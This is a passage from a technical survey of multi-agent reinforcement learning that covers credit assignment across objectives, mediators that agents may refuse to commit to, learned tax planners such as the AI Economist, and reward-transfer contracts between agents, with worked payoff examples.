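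D_MO = H(front) − H(front with that policy replaced)

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area between the front and a chosen reference point. Suppose two teams score (4, 1) and (1, 4), and the reference point is (0, 0). Their rectangles each have area 4 and overlap by 1, so together they cover 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. If the first team scores (2, 1) without rover P, the area falls to 5, so P's credit is 2. If it scores (4, 0) without rover Q, the area falls to 4, so Q's credit is 3. The method then builds new teams by filling each position with a policy from the same position in an existing team, favoring policies with high credit.

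This calculation uses no weights, but the reference point has a similar influence. With the reference point at (−10, −10), the full area is 187, P's credit becomes 22 and Q's stays at 3, so their ranking reverses. This happens because a single team's hypervolume is the product of its scores measured from the reference point, so it needs a meaningful zero, as the product rule does. Thakar and colleagues warn that D_MO is sensitive to the choice of reference point and that the computation needed for hypervolume grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

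In their tests, over five runs, D_MO beat a standard evolutionary algorithm that judges only whole teams. They also tried a cruder credit, the hypervolume of the entire front that a policy's team belongs to. This did considerably better than D_MO when rewards were plentiful and slightly worse when they were sparse. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) reports a gain of up to 20% from D_MO with sparse rewards.

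*Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning* (Dixit and Tumer, 2026) introduces Multiagent Pareto-Led Exploration (MAPLE), which trains several policies, each with its own fixed preference weights, and creates random variants of them. It then assembles teams from the policies, the variants and an archive. MAPLE adds a team's policies to the archive if the team is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other team beats it on all objectives. Because a team can include agents with different weights, MAPLE can keep the combinations that work without having to predict which ones will.

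Dixit and Tumer tested MAPLE on a gathering task in which nectar is worth more than sap but takes several agents to collect. Over ten seeds, MAPLE had a hypervolume of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for MO-AIM, an earlier method that also selects teams by Pareto front, and 0.51 for a version of MAPPO that trains on weighted sums. MAPLE's lead over MO-AIM is smaller than the variation between seeds. Dixit and Tumer also report that MAPLE has the lowest sparsity, meaning the smallest gaps along the front, but their table lists 0.018 for MAPLE and 0.01 for the MAPPO version.

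### Signs of trouble in training

Learned weights can fail even while the reward curve rises, so it helps to log the weights, the guiding returns and the team return separately.

If the agents' weights become identical, the method has become ordinary training with one shared set of weights. That may be fine, because some tasks don't need specialisation. A designer can test whether different weights help by replacing every agent's weights with the average and seeing whether the team return falls. Weights that differ can also be useless. In PCMA and MIRL-D, where the policy receives the weights as an input, a designer can swap two agents' weights after training. If the agents' behaviour stays the same, the policy has learned to ignore the weights. This second check doesn't work for MIRL-S, which doesn't use the weights after training.

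When training is unstable, the weights and the team return oscillate together. The natural remedy is to update the weights more slowly, so the policies have time to adapt.

When individual guidance outweighs the team signal, the guiding returns keep rising while the team return stays flat or falls. In Cooperative Spread, for example, both agents might get steadily closer to the same landmark. In PCMA, an earlier sign of the problem is a high share of steps on which the combined advantage and A_team have opposite signs. This means λ₂ is too large.

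## Training a mediator that agents may refuse

The *prisoner's dilemma* shows how a selfish agent can exploit one trained on a summed reward. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Ivanov and colleagues use these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 defects | 0, 0 | 7, −5 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | −5, 7 | 2, 2 |

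A selfish agent defects, because defecting earns 0 instead of −5 against a defector and 7 instead of 2 against a cooperator. Two selfish agents therefore get 0 each. Training both on the sum of their rewards solves this. The sum is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating is best whatever the other agent does. But an agent trained on the sum also keeps cooperating with a selfish agent, losing 5 each time while the selfish agent gains 7.

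Ivanov and colleagues therefore want an outcome that is both good for the group and an *equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The only equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, so they have to add something to it.

### A third option

Monderer and Tennenholtz's 2009 mediator does not change the payoffs, but lets each agent choose to have the mediator act for it. Ivanov and colleagues call this choice *committing*. The agents that commit form a *coalition*, and the mediator has a strategy for every possible coalition. The other agents act independently.

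Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both commit, and defects for an agent that commits alone. Agent 1's payoffs are then

| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 defects | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Agent 1 commits | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent commits too, since each then receives 2. This gives a selfish agent a reason to commit, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium because committing alone gains nothing.

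Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games, where all the players are in the same position, there is always a mediator that makes it an equilibrium for everyone to commit and achieves the highest possible total. Letting players refuse therefore need not lower the group's total in these games. But their mediator follows a fixed strategy that somebody has to work out in advance, which is impractical in a long game with many situations.

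### Training the mediator alongside the agents

Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator and the agents together. Each agent has its own policy and critic and learns only from its own experience and reward. Many multi-agent methods save computation by giving all agents the same network. Ivanov and colleagues keep the networks separate because, with a shared network, an agent that learned to exploit the others would also teach them to exploit it. If the agents then cooperated, that would not show that they had a selfish reason to. The only change to the agents is the extra action, "commit".

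The mediator's reward is the sum of the coalition members' rewards. Its policy network takes one member's observation, that member's index and the list of agents that have committed, and outputs the probabilities of that member's actions. Choosing for one member at a time avoids having to handle all the joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of members.

The mediator's critic takes every agent's observations and the list of coalition members. It predicts a separate return for each agent, including those outside the coalition. Let Vᵢ(C) be its prediction for agent i when the coalition is C. If agent i has committed, the critic can also estimate Vᵢ(C without i), the return agent i would have had by staying out. Only one of the two happens, so the difference is never directly observed in the training data.

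After each step, the mediator calculates for every agent j

δⱼ = rⱼ + γVⱼ(next step) − Vⱼ(this step)

which is how much better the step turned out for agent j than the critic had predicted. The *naive* mediator makes an action it took for agent i more likely in proportion to the sum of δⱼ over all members. This trains it to maximise the coalition's total, but gives no agent a reason to join. The *constrained* mediator also has to meet two conditions:

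- *Incentive compatibility*: agents in the coalition do at least as well as they would outside it, so Vᵢ(C) ≥ Vᵢ(C without i) on average.
- *Encouragement*: agents outside the coalition do no better than they would inside it, so Vⱼ(C with j) ≥ Vⱼ(C) on average.

The averages are over the coalitions that actually form, because agents decide whether to commit before they know who else will. Both conditions require an agent to do at least as well by committing as by staying out. The mediator meets the first by treating members better and the second by making it less attractive to stay out. It can always meet both by acting for each member exactly as that member would have acted alone, but then it achieves nothing.

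Each condition has a *multiplier* for each agent, a positive number that grows while the condition fails and shrinks while it holds with room to spare. With λᵢ for incentive compatibility, μⱼ for encouragement and a small step size α, the updates are

log λᵢ ← log λᵢ − α (Vᵢ(C) − Vᵢ(C without i))

log μⱼ ← log μⱼ − α (Vⱼ(C with j) − Vⱼ(C))

Suppose agent i would do 0.5 better outside the coalition. With α at 0.001, the value Ivanov and colleagues used, the multiplier λᵢ grows by 0.05% per update and by about 65% over a thousand updates. The multipliers are updated once for each update of the policies and critics. In theory they should depend on the situation, but a single number per agent and condition was enough in most of the tests.

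### A weighted sum with moving weights

Ivanov and colleagues point out that the constrained mediator is in effect maximising a weighted sum of rewards. When it chooses an action for agent i, the sum is

(members' rewards) + λᵢrᵢ − (outsiders' rewards, each multiplied by its μⱼ)

Suppose red and blue have committed and a third car, green, has not. If λ is 0.5 for red and 0.1 for blue, and μ is 0.3 for green, the mediator steers red to increase 1.5 × red + blue − 0.3 × green, and steers blue to increase red + 1.1 × blue − 0.3 × green. There is no single team reward, because the mediator uses a different mixture of rewards for each member of the coalition.

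The multipliers are adjusted by comparing an agent's return inside the coalition with its return outside. They can't change how that comparison is defined, so they don't shift towards whichever reward is easiest to raise. The designer still chose the criterion, which is to maximise the members' total return without giving any of them a reason to leave.

The extra weight λᵢ can also stop the mediator from cooperating. When both agents in the prisoner's dilemma above have committed, cooperating on agent 1's behalf lowers agent 1's payoff by 5 and raises agent 2's by 7. This increases the weighted sum only if 5 × (1 + λ₁) is less than 7, or λ₁ is below 0.4. If both multipliers are above 0.4, the mediator defects for both agents, who then get 0 whether they commit or not. The incentive-compatibility condition holds with equality, so the multipliers do not come back down. This happens because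 the mediator chooses each member's action using only that member's multiplier, which Ivanov and colleagues did to simplify credit assignment.

The negative weights on outsiders also need care, because a large μⱼ would make harming outsiders worthwhile in a game where members could do so with little loss to themselves. Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator does not punish outsiders, and that members only cooperate less often while the coalition is incomplete. That is true of their games, where the worst a member can do to an outsider is stop helping.

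### Free-riding on a public good

The encouragement condition makes no difference with two agents, because if one stays outside the coalition, the mediator acts only for its opponent. With three agents, an outsider can benefit from the cooperation of the other two.

In a *public good game*, each player has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. With three players, the contributions are doubled and shared equally among all three, so each player's reward is two thirds of the number of contributors, minus one if that player contributed:

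| Contributors | Reward for a contributor | Reward for a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

The naive mediator does what is best for the coalition, so it keeps the player's unit if only one player commits and contributes the members' units if two or three do. Once two players have committed, the third stays out because it gets 4/3 that way and 1 by joining. Neither member gains by leaving, because the mediator would then stop contributing and both would get 0. The average reward is two thirds of what full cooperation would bring.

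If the mediator contributes with probability p when only two players have committed, the outsider expects 4p/3. At p = 0.75 this equals 1, and the outsider no longer gains by staying out. A lower p would also deter free-riding, as would refusing to contribute until all three have committed. But each member of a two-player coalition expects p/3, so p = 0.75 gives them the most while still deterring free-riding. They expect 0.25, compared with 0.33 if the mediator always contributes.

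Ivanov and colleagues tested this with 3, 10 and 25 agents over ten seeds. The contributions were doubled in the two smaller games and multiplied by five in the largest. A reward of 1 means that everybody contributes:

| Agents | Reward, no mediator | Reward, naive | Reward, constrained | Commit to naive | Commit to constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 | 66% | 92% |
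| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 | 16% | 96% |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 | 12% | 93% |

With three agents, the naive mediator's results are close to the predicted two thirds. The constrained mediator learned to contribute with a probability of 0.774 when two agents had committed. At that probability, an agent that stays out while both others commit gets 1.03, slightly more than it would get by committing. But if only one other agent commits, it gets 0.26 by committing and nothing by staying out. If each agent independently commits 91.6% of the time, the observed rate, an agent's expected reward is about 0.875 for committing and about 0.866 for staying out.

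In the two larger games, a contributor gets back only a fifth of each unit contributed, so a coalition needs at least six members before contributing benefits them. Under the naive mediator, coalitions averaged 1.6 of the 10 agents in one game and 3 of the 25 in the other, and the mediator hardly ever contributed. With the constraints, the agents achieved more than 80% of the possible gain, compared with almost no cooperation without them.

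### Committing for longer

So far, agents can reconsider at every step. The *commitment window* k makes them commit for k steps at a time. The conditions then have to hold only over the whole window, so an agent can lose reward early in the window if the mediator makes up for it later.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives agent 1 a reward of −1 and agent 2 a reward of 4 in the first step, then gives each agent 2 in the second. Mutual defection gives both agents 0 in either step. When the agents could decide at each step, agent 1 committed only about 1% of the time in the first step, so the two agents could earn a combined total of only 4, all from the second step. With k = 2, agent 1 gains −1 + 2 = 1 overall, and it committed 99% of the time, which raised the achievable total to 7.

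The effect is larger in a public good game that lasts ten turns. Three players start with one unit each. Every turn, each player can contribute half of what they hold, and all holdings carry over to the next turn. If all three always contribute, their holdings grow by half each turn and end at 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 each. If one player never contributes while the other two always do, that player has 1.67 instead of 1.5 after the first turn but ends with only 15.7, and the other two end with 4.7 each.

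| Commitment | Reward, naive | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| One turn at a time | 0.145 | 0.478 |
| Whole game | 0.963 | 0.986 |

With one-turn commitments, the naive mediator's reward of 0.145 matches what would happen if one agent never committed, since the three agents' holdings would then average 8.3 out of a possible 57.7. The constraints help, but having agents commit for the whole game helps more and makes the constraints almost unnecessary. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that using one fixed multiplier per agent limits the constrained mediator when agents can reconsider each turn. With ten agents, the naive mediator's reward was 0 and the constrained mediator's was 0.729, and even a constrained mediator with whole-game commitments did not get every agent to commit.

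A longer window also weakens the right to refuse. Handing over control for a few seconds at a crossing is a small risk, but a passenger who hands it over for the whole journey cannot take it back if the mediator turns out to favour other cars.

### No worse off, but compared with what?

A mediator can meet every condition and still divide the gains very unequally. In another variant of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Agent 2 can also sacrifice its own payoff, which leaves it with nothing and gives agent 1 a payoff of 5. The naive mediator learned to choose the sacrifice because the total of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so agent 2 almost never committed.

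The incentive-compatibility condition limits how often the mediator can call for the sacrifice. If the mediator calls for it a fraction s of the time and has both agents cooperate otherwise, agent 2 gets 2(1 − s) on average, which must be at least the 1 it gets by defecting. The highest total allowed is therefore 4.5, at s = 0.5. Over 50 seeds, the constrained mediator learned an s of about 0.4 and achieved a total of about 4.35, compared with 2 without a mediator.

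At the optimum, agent 1 gets 3.5 and agent 2 gets 1, which agent 2 would have had anyway. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because no member has a lower expected payoff than it would get alone. Many people would expect more of a fair division. For example, a mediator that maximised the Nash product of the two agents' gains over mutual defection would call for the sacrifice only one time in twelve, giving the agents 2.25 and 1.83. The total would drop from 4.5 to 4.08, but both agents would do better than under mutual defection.

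An earlier design uses a different baseline for "no worse off". McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, have each agent submit an action and state whether it delegates. The mediator works out what everybody would get from the submitted actions. If at least two agents have delegated, it then looks for new actions for them that

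maximise Σ uᵢ(new actions), with uᵢ(new actions) ≥ uᵢ(submitted actions) for every delegating agent i

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and the sum runs over the delegating agents. The other agents' actions stay as submitted. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection pays 1 each and mutual cooperation 2, both agents can submit "defect" and delegate. The mediator replaces the result with mutual cooperation, because both agents gain.

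With two players, delegating an action to the Pareto Mediator is never worse than taking it directly. McAleer and colleagues also prove that, if neither player randomises, the total reward in any equilibrium where both delegate is at least as high as in any equilibrium of the original game. With more players, however, an agent may do better by refusing. In the three-player public good game, suppose everybody submits "keep" and two players delegate. The mediator has those two contribute, which raises their reward from 0 to 1/3 each, and the outsider gets 4/3 but would get only 1 by delegating as well. The Pareto Mediator therefore leaves the same free-rider as the naive mediator, because it ensures only that those who delegate do no worse than if nobody had. To deter free-riders, a mediator must consider what each agent would get by refusing alone.

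McAleer and colleagues compare it with a *Punishing Mediator*, which maximises the total reward if every agent delegates and otherwise uses the agents that delegated to hurt those that didn't. On a restaurant booking platform, if one customer chose a restaurant independently, it would send everyone else there too. The threat makes delegating attractive as long as everybody else delegates, but agents that are still learning rarely all delegate at once. If ten agents each delegate 90% of the time, all ten do so in only 35% of rounds, and the mediator punishes agents in the other 65%.

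The experiments bear this out:

- *Random games*: The Punishing Mediator did as well as the Pareto Mediator with two players and two actions each, but fell further behind as players or actions were added.
- *Matching*: Agents earned a reward only if they chose each other as partners. The Pareto Mediator paired up delegating agents who had no match, and its lead grew with the number of agents.
- *Restaurants*: Customers chose among 300 restaurants with 1 to 10 places each, and the mediator predicted their tastes from Yelp reviews. When the predictions were correct, the Pareto Mediator did nearly as well as a planner who assigned everybody. When private tastes outweighed the predictions, it did much better than the planner, because customers could ignore bad suggestions.
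- *Cleanup*: Two agents lived on apples that stopped growing if nobody cleaned a river. They decided at the start of each episode whether to delegate all of it. They learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average reward and that of the worse-off agent rose well above the original game. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator.

The restaurant result is the best practical argument for letting agents refuse. If the mediator's model of what people want is wrong, agents can go back to deciding for themselves, which they can't do under a planner that maximises a mistaken team reward.

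In Cleanup, McAleer and colleagues gave the mediator a pair of policies already trained on the sum of the two agents' rewards, and it used them whenever both agents delegated. Unlike the Pareto rule, it did not check whether either agent would lose by this. The agents could therefore choose whether to join an ordinary team with a summed reward. The lower of the two rewards rose, which suggests that joining was good for both agents in this game. The same set-up would be a simple option for a designer who already has a well-trained team.

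### Comparisons with other methods

Ivanov and colleagues compare their mediators only with each other and with having no mediator. They explain that they chose games whose best outcome is known and that any method that maximises the total reward can easily find it. A team-reward baseline would get the maximum score in the public good game, since its agents can't refuse. That is a fair reason to leave out this baseline, but not other methods for agents that keep their own interests.

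*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides one such comparison, using the code that Ivanov and colleagues released. The paper's own method, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), has no mediator. At every step, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. If all accept, the plan is binding. Otherwise, they all act independently. The agents learn how their proposals affect the others' decisions to accept. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if they all acted independently.

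In a prisoner's dilemma, DCL learned to cooperate and the naive mediator came second, in results averaged over ten seeds. The constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happened because value estimates were inaccurate and the training objective shifted whenever the multipliers changed. The problem with large multipliers described above may also have contributed. In their game, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the mediator stops cooperating once the multipliers exceed 1. The constraints were also unnecessary, because a naive mediator already gives both agents a reason to commit. It therefore seems sensible to start with the naive version and add constraints only if agents refuse to commit.

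DCL also did best in two longer games. In one, a player who gives way loses 1 and the other gains 2, so no single step can benefit both. The agents learned to take turns by making binding plans for several steps at once. A mediator would need a commitment window of at least two steps to do the same.

Requiring unanimous agreement doesn't end free-riding, however. Zhu and colleagues tested DCL with the penalty on public good games in which contributions grow by half, and report that it scales well because agents accepted more than 99% of the plans. Their welfare figures are less encouraging. If everybody contributes, the group gains half a unit per agent:

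| Agents | Total welfare | Highest possible | Fewest contributors who all gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.66 | 5.0 | 7 |

With five agents, the total is almost exactly what four contributors would produce, and with ten it is between the totals for seven and eight. The agents appear to have settled on plans with just enough contributors that each one still gains something, while the rest contribute nothing. Nobody has a reason to reject such a plan, because rejecting it would mean getting nothing. The encouragement condition addresses this problem, which may be why Ivanov and colleagues' constrained mediator kept 83% of the possible gain with ten agents, compared with 73% here. The comparison is rough because the two games have different multipliers.

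### Mediators written by the agents

The agents can also design the mediator themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models do this in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public good game. Each model proposes a mediator by specifying how the mediator will act for every number of delegating players. The models vote on the proposals, and then each decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, but did not train the models.

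Welfare averaged 0.072 without a mediator and 0.695 with one, on a scale where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 that everybody cooperates. Contracts, in which the players agree on payments to each other, reached 0.801. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection among the six models by letting those that earned more take up a larger share of the population over 1,000 steps. Under this selection for selfish success, welfare rose to 1.000 with mediation and fell to 0.021 without it. The 1.000 describes only the models that came to dominate, not all six.

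The weaker models did poorly both as players and as writers of mediators. GPT-4o, the oldest, scored only 0.243 with mediation and sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even after working out that delegating was best. It also wrote some of the worst mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators, but the rate was about 22% lower in the public good game and a pricing game. As in the original theory, everybody defecting remained an equilibrium, so even a good mediator works only if agents expect the others to delegate.

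### What the mediator has to know

Most of the evidence comes from small games with known solutions. Cleanup, the richest environment tested, had only two agents. Ivanov and colleagues also check only whether a single agent would gain by leaving, although several might gain by leaving together. Monderer and Tennenholtz wanted mediators that also withstand group departures, but 25 agents can form more than 33 million groups, and Ivanov and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

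The mediator also needs a trusted central party to run it, even after training, because it controls every agent that commits. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography might replace the central party. Agents keep control of their own actions under schemes based on taxes or contracts, and under mediators that choose leaders, as in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

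During training, the critic needs every agent's observations and rewards. Outside a simulator, people with conflicting interests would have to report how much they value each outcome, and they might not be honest. An agent that understated what it gets from the coalition would raise its own λᵢ, and the mediator would then give its reward more weight. In the game with the sacrifice, agent 2 could do this to be sacrificed less often. Ivanov and colleagues' agents can't pretend to commit, because the mediator takes over as soon as they commit, but the method doesn't stop them from misreporting their rewards.

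## Changing leaders, taxes or payments instead of acting for the agents

A city usually can't take over the cars at a crossing, but it can decide who has right of way, charge a toll or let drivers pay each other to wait. Researchers have trained learners to do similar things in simulated societies.

### Choosing who goes first

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies games in which a leader acts first and the followers respond. In its introductory example, X and Y spend their evenings together, but X prefers the cinema and Y the ballet. Each evening, the leader gets a reward of 2 and the follower gets 1. Over two evenings, X gets 4 and Y gets 2 if X leads both times, but each gets 3 if they take turns.

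A mediator chooses the leader before each step. It maximises a fairness measure of the agents' total returns, which in all the experiments is the lowest return. Because the minimum of the totals can't be split into one number per step, the mediator learns a Q-function whose output is a list, with a predicted return for every agent. In essence, it picks the leader with the highest

φ(h + Q(s, leader))

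where φ is the fairness measure and h lists the rewards that the agents have received so far. After X has led on the first evening, h is (2, 1). For the second evening, Q is (2, 1) if X leads and (1, 2) if Y leads. The lowest entry is 1 either way, so the predictions alone don't favour anyone. Adding h gives (4, 2) and (3, 3), and the mediator picks Y. The paper's own equation adds h to the reward at every step instead of once. In a four-step game the first reward then counts about four times and the last one only once, which someone building such a system would probably want to correct.

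The history also gives leaders a reason to be fair. In the paper's version of the game Chicken, a leader who drives straight gets 7 and the follower gets 2. If the leader brakes, both get 6. A selfish agent that leads all four steps totals 28, and the other agent totals 8. If two selfish agents alternate as leader, each drives straight on its turns and both total 18. If they braked every time, both would total 24. In one test, agent A led unless it was already ahead. It learned to brake for the first three steps and drive straight on the fourth, when it had no later turn as leader to lose.

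The full method therefore adds a threat at the end of the game. The mediator can move reward between the agents, up to the largest gap between their rewards on the last step. That gap is 5 here, so driving straight could leave A with 2 instead of 6.

The experiments, with two or four agents and five runs each, compared the full mediator with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, a vote among the agents, and simpler mediators without the history or the threat. The full mediator reached the highest possible minimum reward in Chicken and came close in a prisoner's dilemma. In a third game, a leader could choose a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to the follower, or one worth 4 to each. When only one of two agents was tempted by the unequal resource, a mediator without history eventually did as well as the full one by letting the other agent lead. When both were tempted, only the full mediator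 reliably produced the fair choice.

In the two-agent versions of all these games, the fair action also has the highest total: 12 against 9 in Chicken, 3 against 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 against 6 in the resource game. Agents trained on the sum of their rewards would choose it too, so the experiments don't show how the mediator behaves when the fair action lowers the total. The experiments also use simple followers that always take the action with the highest immediate reward, and no agent can refuse the mediator's choice of leader.

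### Setting taxes

The best-known learned planner comes from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). Its agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. They differ in building skill, so some become builders and others earn income by selling materials. The planner observes trades but not skills. It sets the tax rate for every income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) adds voting to the simulation. Its planner has 22 settings for each of seven brackets, which makes about 2.5 billion possible tax schedules.

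An agent's utility rises with its money, but more slowly as it gets richer, and falls with the work it does. The planner maximises either an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes, or equality times productivity. If a tax raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers productivity from 100 to 90, the product rises from 50 to 54. A product of totals can't be split into fixed rewards for each step, so the planner's reward is the change in the measure since the previous step. Apart from discounting, these changes add up to the final value.

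Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, a simplified version of US federal rates, and the Saez formula, a standard result in tax theory. The formula calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and their *elasticity*, meaning how strongly earnings respond to taxes. In a one-step economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same rates. In the full simulation, the planner had the highest welfare, measured both by weighted utility and by equality times productivity. With four agents, it beat the formula by 8% on the first measure and 12% on the second. With ten agents, the margins were 2% and 8.6%.

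For the comparison, Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that gave the formula its best result, about 3, instead of using the 0.87 estimated by an ordinary regression. The formula's remaining weakness is that it treats people's decisions as independent. In the simulation, a tax that only the most skilled builder paid also lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents, because the builder bought less from them.

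The ranking of the two conventional taxes depended on the measure. The Saez rates always beat the US rates on weighted utility but often lost to them on equality times productivity. The planner can optimise either measure, but that doesn't show which one is preferable.

High earners also learned to lower their tax by shifting income between years. The learned schedule taxed income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side much less. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 59 a year, or 118 in total. If it earns 300 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays only 78. Under the US rates, which rise with income, concentrating income in one year doesn't lower the tax, and Zheng and colleagues did not observe agents doing it.

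### What later simulators found

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner observes with a constant. Over three runs in the original economy, the planner performed the same as before, so a fixed tax schedule would have done as well there as one that reacts to events.

They then compared the AI Economist's method with simpler ones in three other games. A *bandit* treats each complete set of tax rates or payments as one option and keeps track of how well each option works. MetaGrad is a more elaborate planner that follows gradients through the agents' learning. Gasztowtt and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to propose rates after seeing the results of earlier proposals. The table gives the agents' total reward, averaged over ten runs:

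| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | 44.7 | 43.9 | 23.5 |
| ε-greedy bandit | 44.0 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| UCB bandit | 47.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 | 35.6 | 25.3 |
| MetaGrad | 16.5 | 16.4 | 2.5 |

The AI Economist's method did best only in Clean Up, where most combinations of payments work badly. It could set each payment separately, while a bandit had to try whole combinations. The language model needed far fewer evaluation steps, about 36,000 in Harvest compared with 984,000 for the AI Economist. Neither count includes the steps in which agents adapted to each new tax. Another language model planner, in *TaxAgent* (2025), produced the best outcome of the four tax systems tested, which included the Saez formula.

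### When both levels learn at once

These planners face *two-level learning*, in which the planner changes the agents' rewards and the agents' responses change the planner's reward. Suppose a higher tax increases equality at once, but workers take a hundred steps to cut their hours. A planner that evaluates the tax after ten steps measures only the gain in equality and raises the tax further. When output falls, it cuts the tax, but workers are slow to increase their hours again, so the cut appears not to help. Tax rates and output may keep swinging.

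Zheng and colleagues' main remedy is to train the agents before the planner starts to optimise. The agents learn first without taxes, then under almost random ones, so that they can respond sensibly to any tax schedule. The penalty for working also rises gradually, because agents penalised for effort before they can earn anything may learn to do nothing. Once the agents and planner learn together, a bonus for randomness keeps either from changing too abruptly.

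The planner can also move more slowly than the agents. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, varied the length of the tax year in an economy whose workers and planner are language models that adapt to the history in their prompts:

| Steps in a tax year | Total steps | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
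| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

The runs with short tax years were also shorter overall, but the planner had between 23 and 47 tax years in every run, so it didn't fail for lack of attempts. The workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, which is consistent with the lack of any gain from tax years longer than 128 steps.

MetaGrad's poor results may have a similar cause. Because its gradients take a lot of computation, Gasztowtt and colleagues let the agents adapt for only one episode per change. In some Harvest runs, MetaGrad raised the lowest tax rate so much that the agents stopped harvesting.

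Convergence doesn't guarantee a good rule either. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses a leader that offers side payments to independent agents. Its convergence result concerns a stationary point, where small changes in the payments no longer help. One problem can have several such points, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

The fair-leader mediator and its agents normally take turns learning. In the matrix games, they reached similar results when they learned at the same time, but those games last only four steps and offer few choices.

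### Contracts between the agents

Agents can also change each other's rewards without a planner. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract, a rule for moving reward between agents depending on what happens. If all the agents accept, the contract binds them, though they still choose their own actions. If any agent refuses, they play the original game.

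In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, both agents get −1.5 when only one defects. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. It gets −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both agents accept the contract because each gets −1 when they both cooperate under it, compared with −2 when they both defect without it.

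Voluntary gifts don't have this effect, because a selfish agent has no incentive to pay once it has benefited. Contracts can also achieve outcomes that a mediator without payments can't. In one test, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars approaching a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. The cars lose by letting the ambulance pass, so a mediator that has to leave every agent at least as well off can't make them wait, but with a contract the ambulance can pay them to wait.

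Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of contracts and a fully observed game, selfish agents maximise the total reward under an equilibrium concept that rules out empty threats. In practice, enforcing the contract requires identifying who deviated, which generally means observing everybody's actions. The proposer can also keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could add a signing fee of almost 1, which would leave the other agent barely better off than at −2 and the proposer close to 0. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because an agent may then manoeuvre into a position where it gets more reward by refusing the next contract, and the total can fall. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may lower the total.

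Learning to use contracts is a two-level problem too, because nobody can judge a contract until the agents know how to act under it. For the first nine tenths of training, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) draws contracts at random, and the agents learn how to act under each one and what it is worth to them. MOCA then freezes this behaviour and trains only the decisions to propose, accept or refuse contracts. Like the random taxes, the random contracts prepare agents for many rules before anyone starts choosing among them.

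The tests used two, four and eight agents, with five runs each. In the harder games, MOCA did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total reward, and often much better, except in Harvest with two agents. There, separate selfish learners did best because there were enough apples for both. In a simple public good game with more agents, the controller beat MOCA, but ordinary training with contracts did about as well as the controller.

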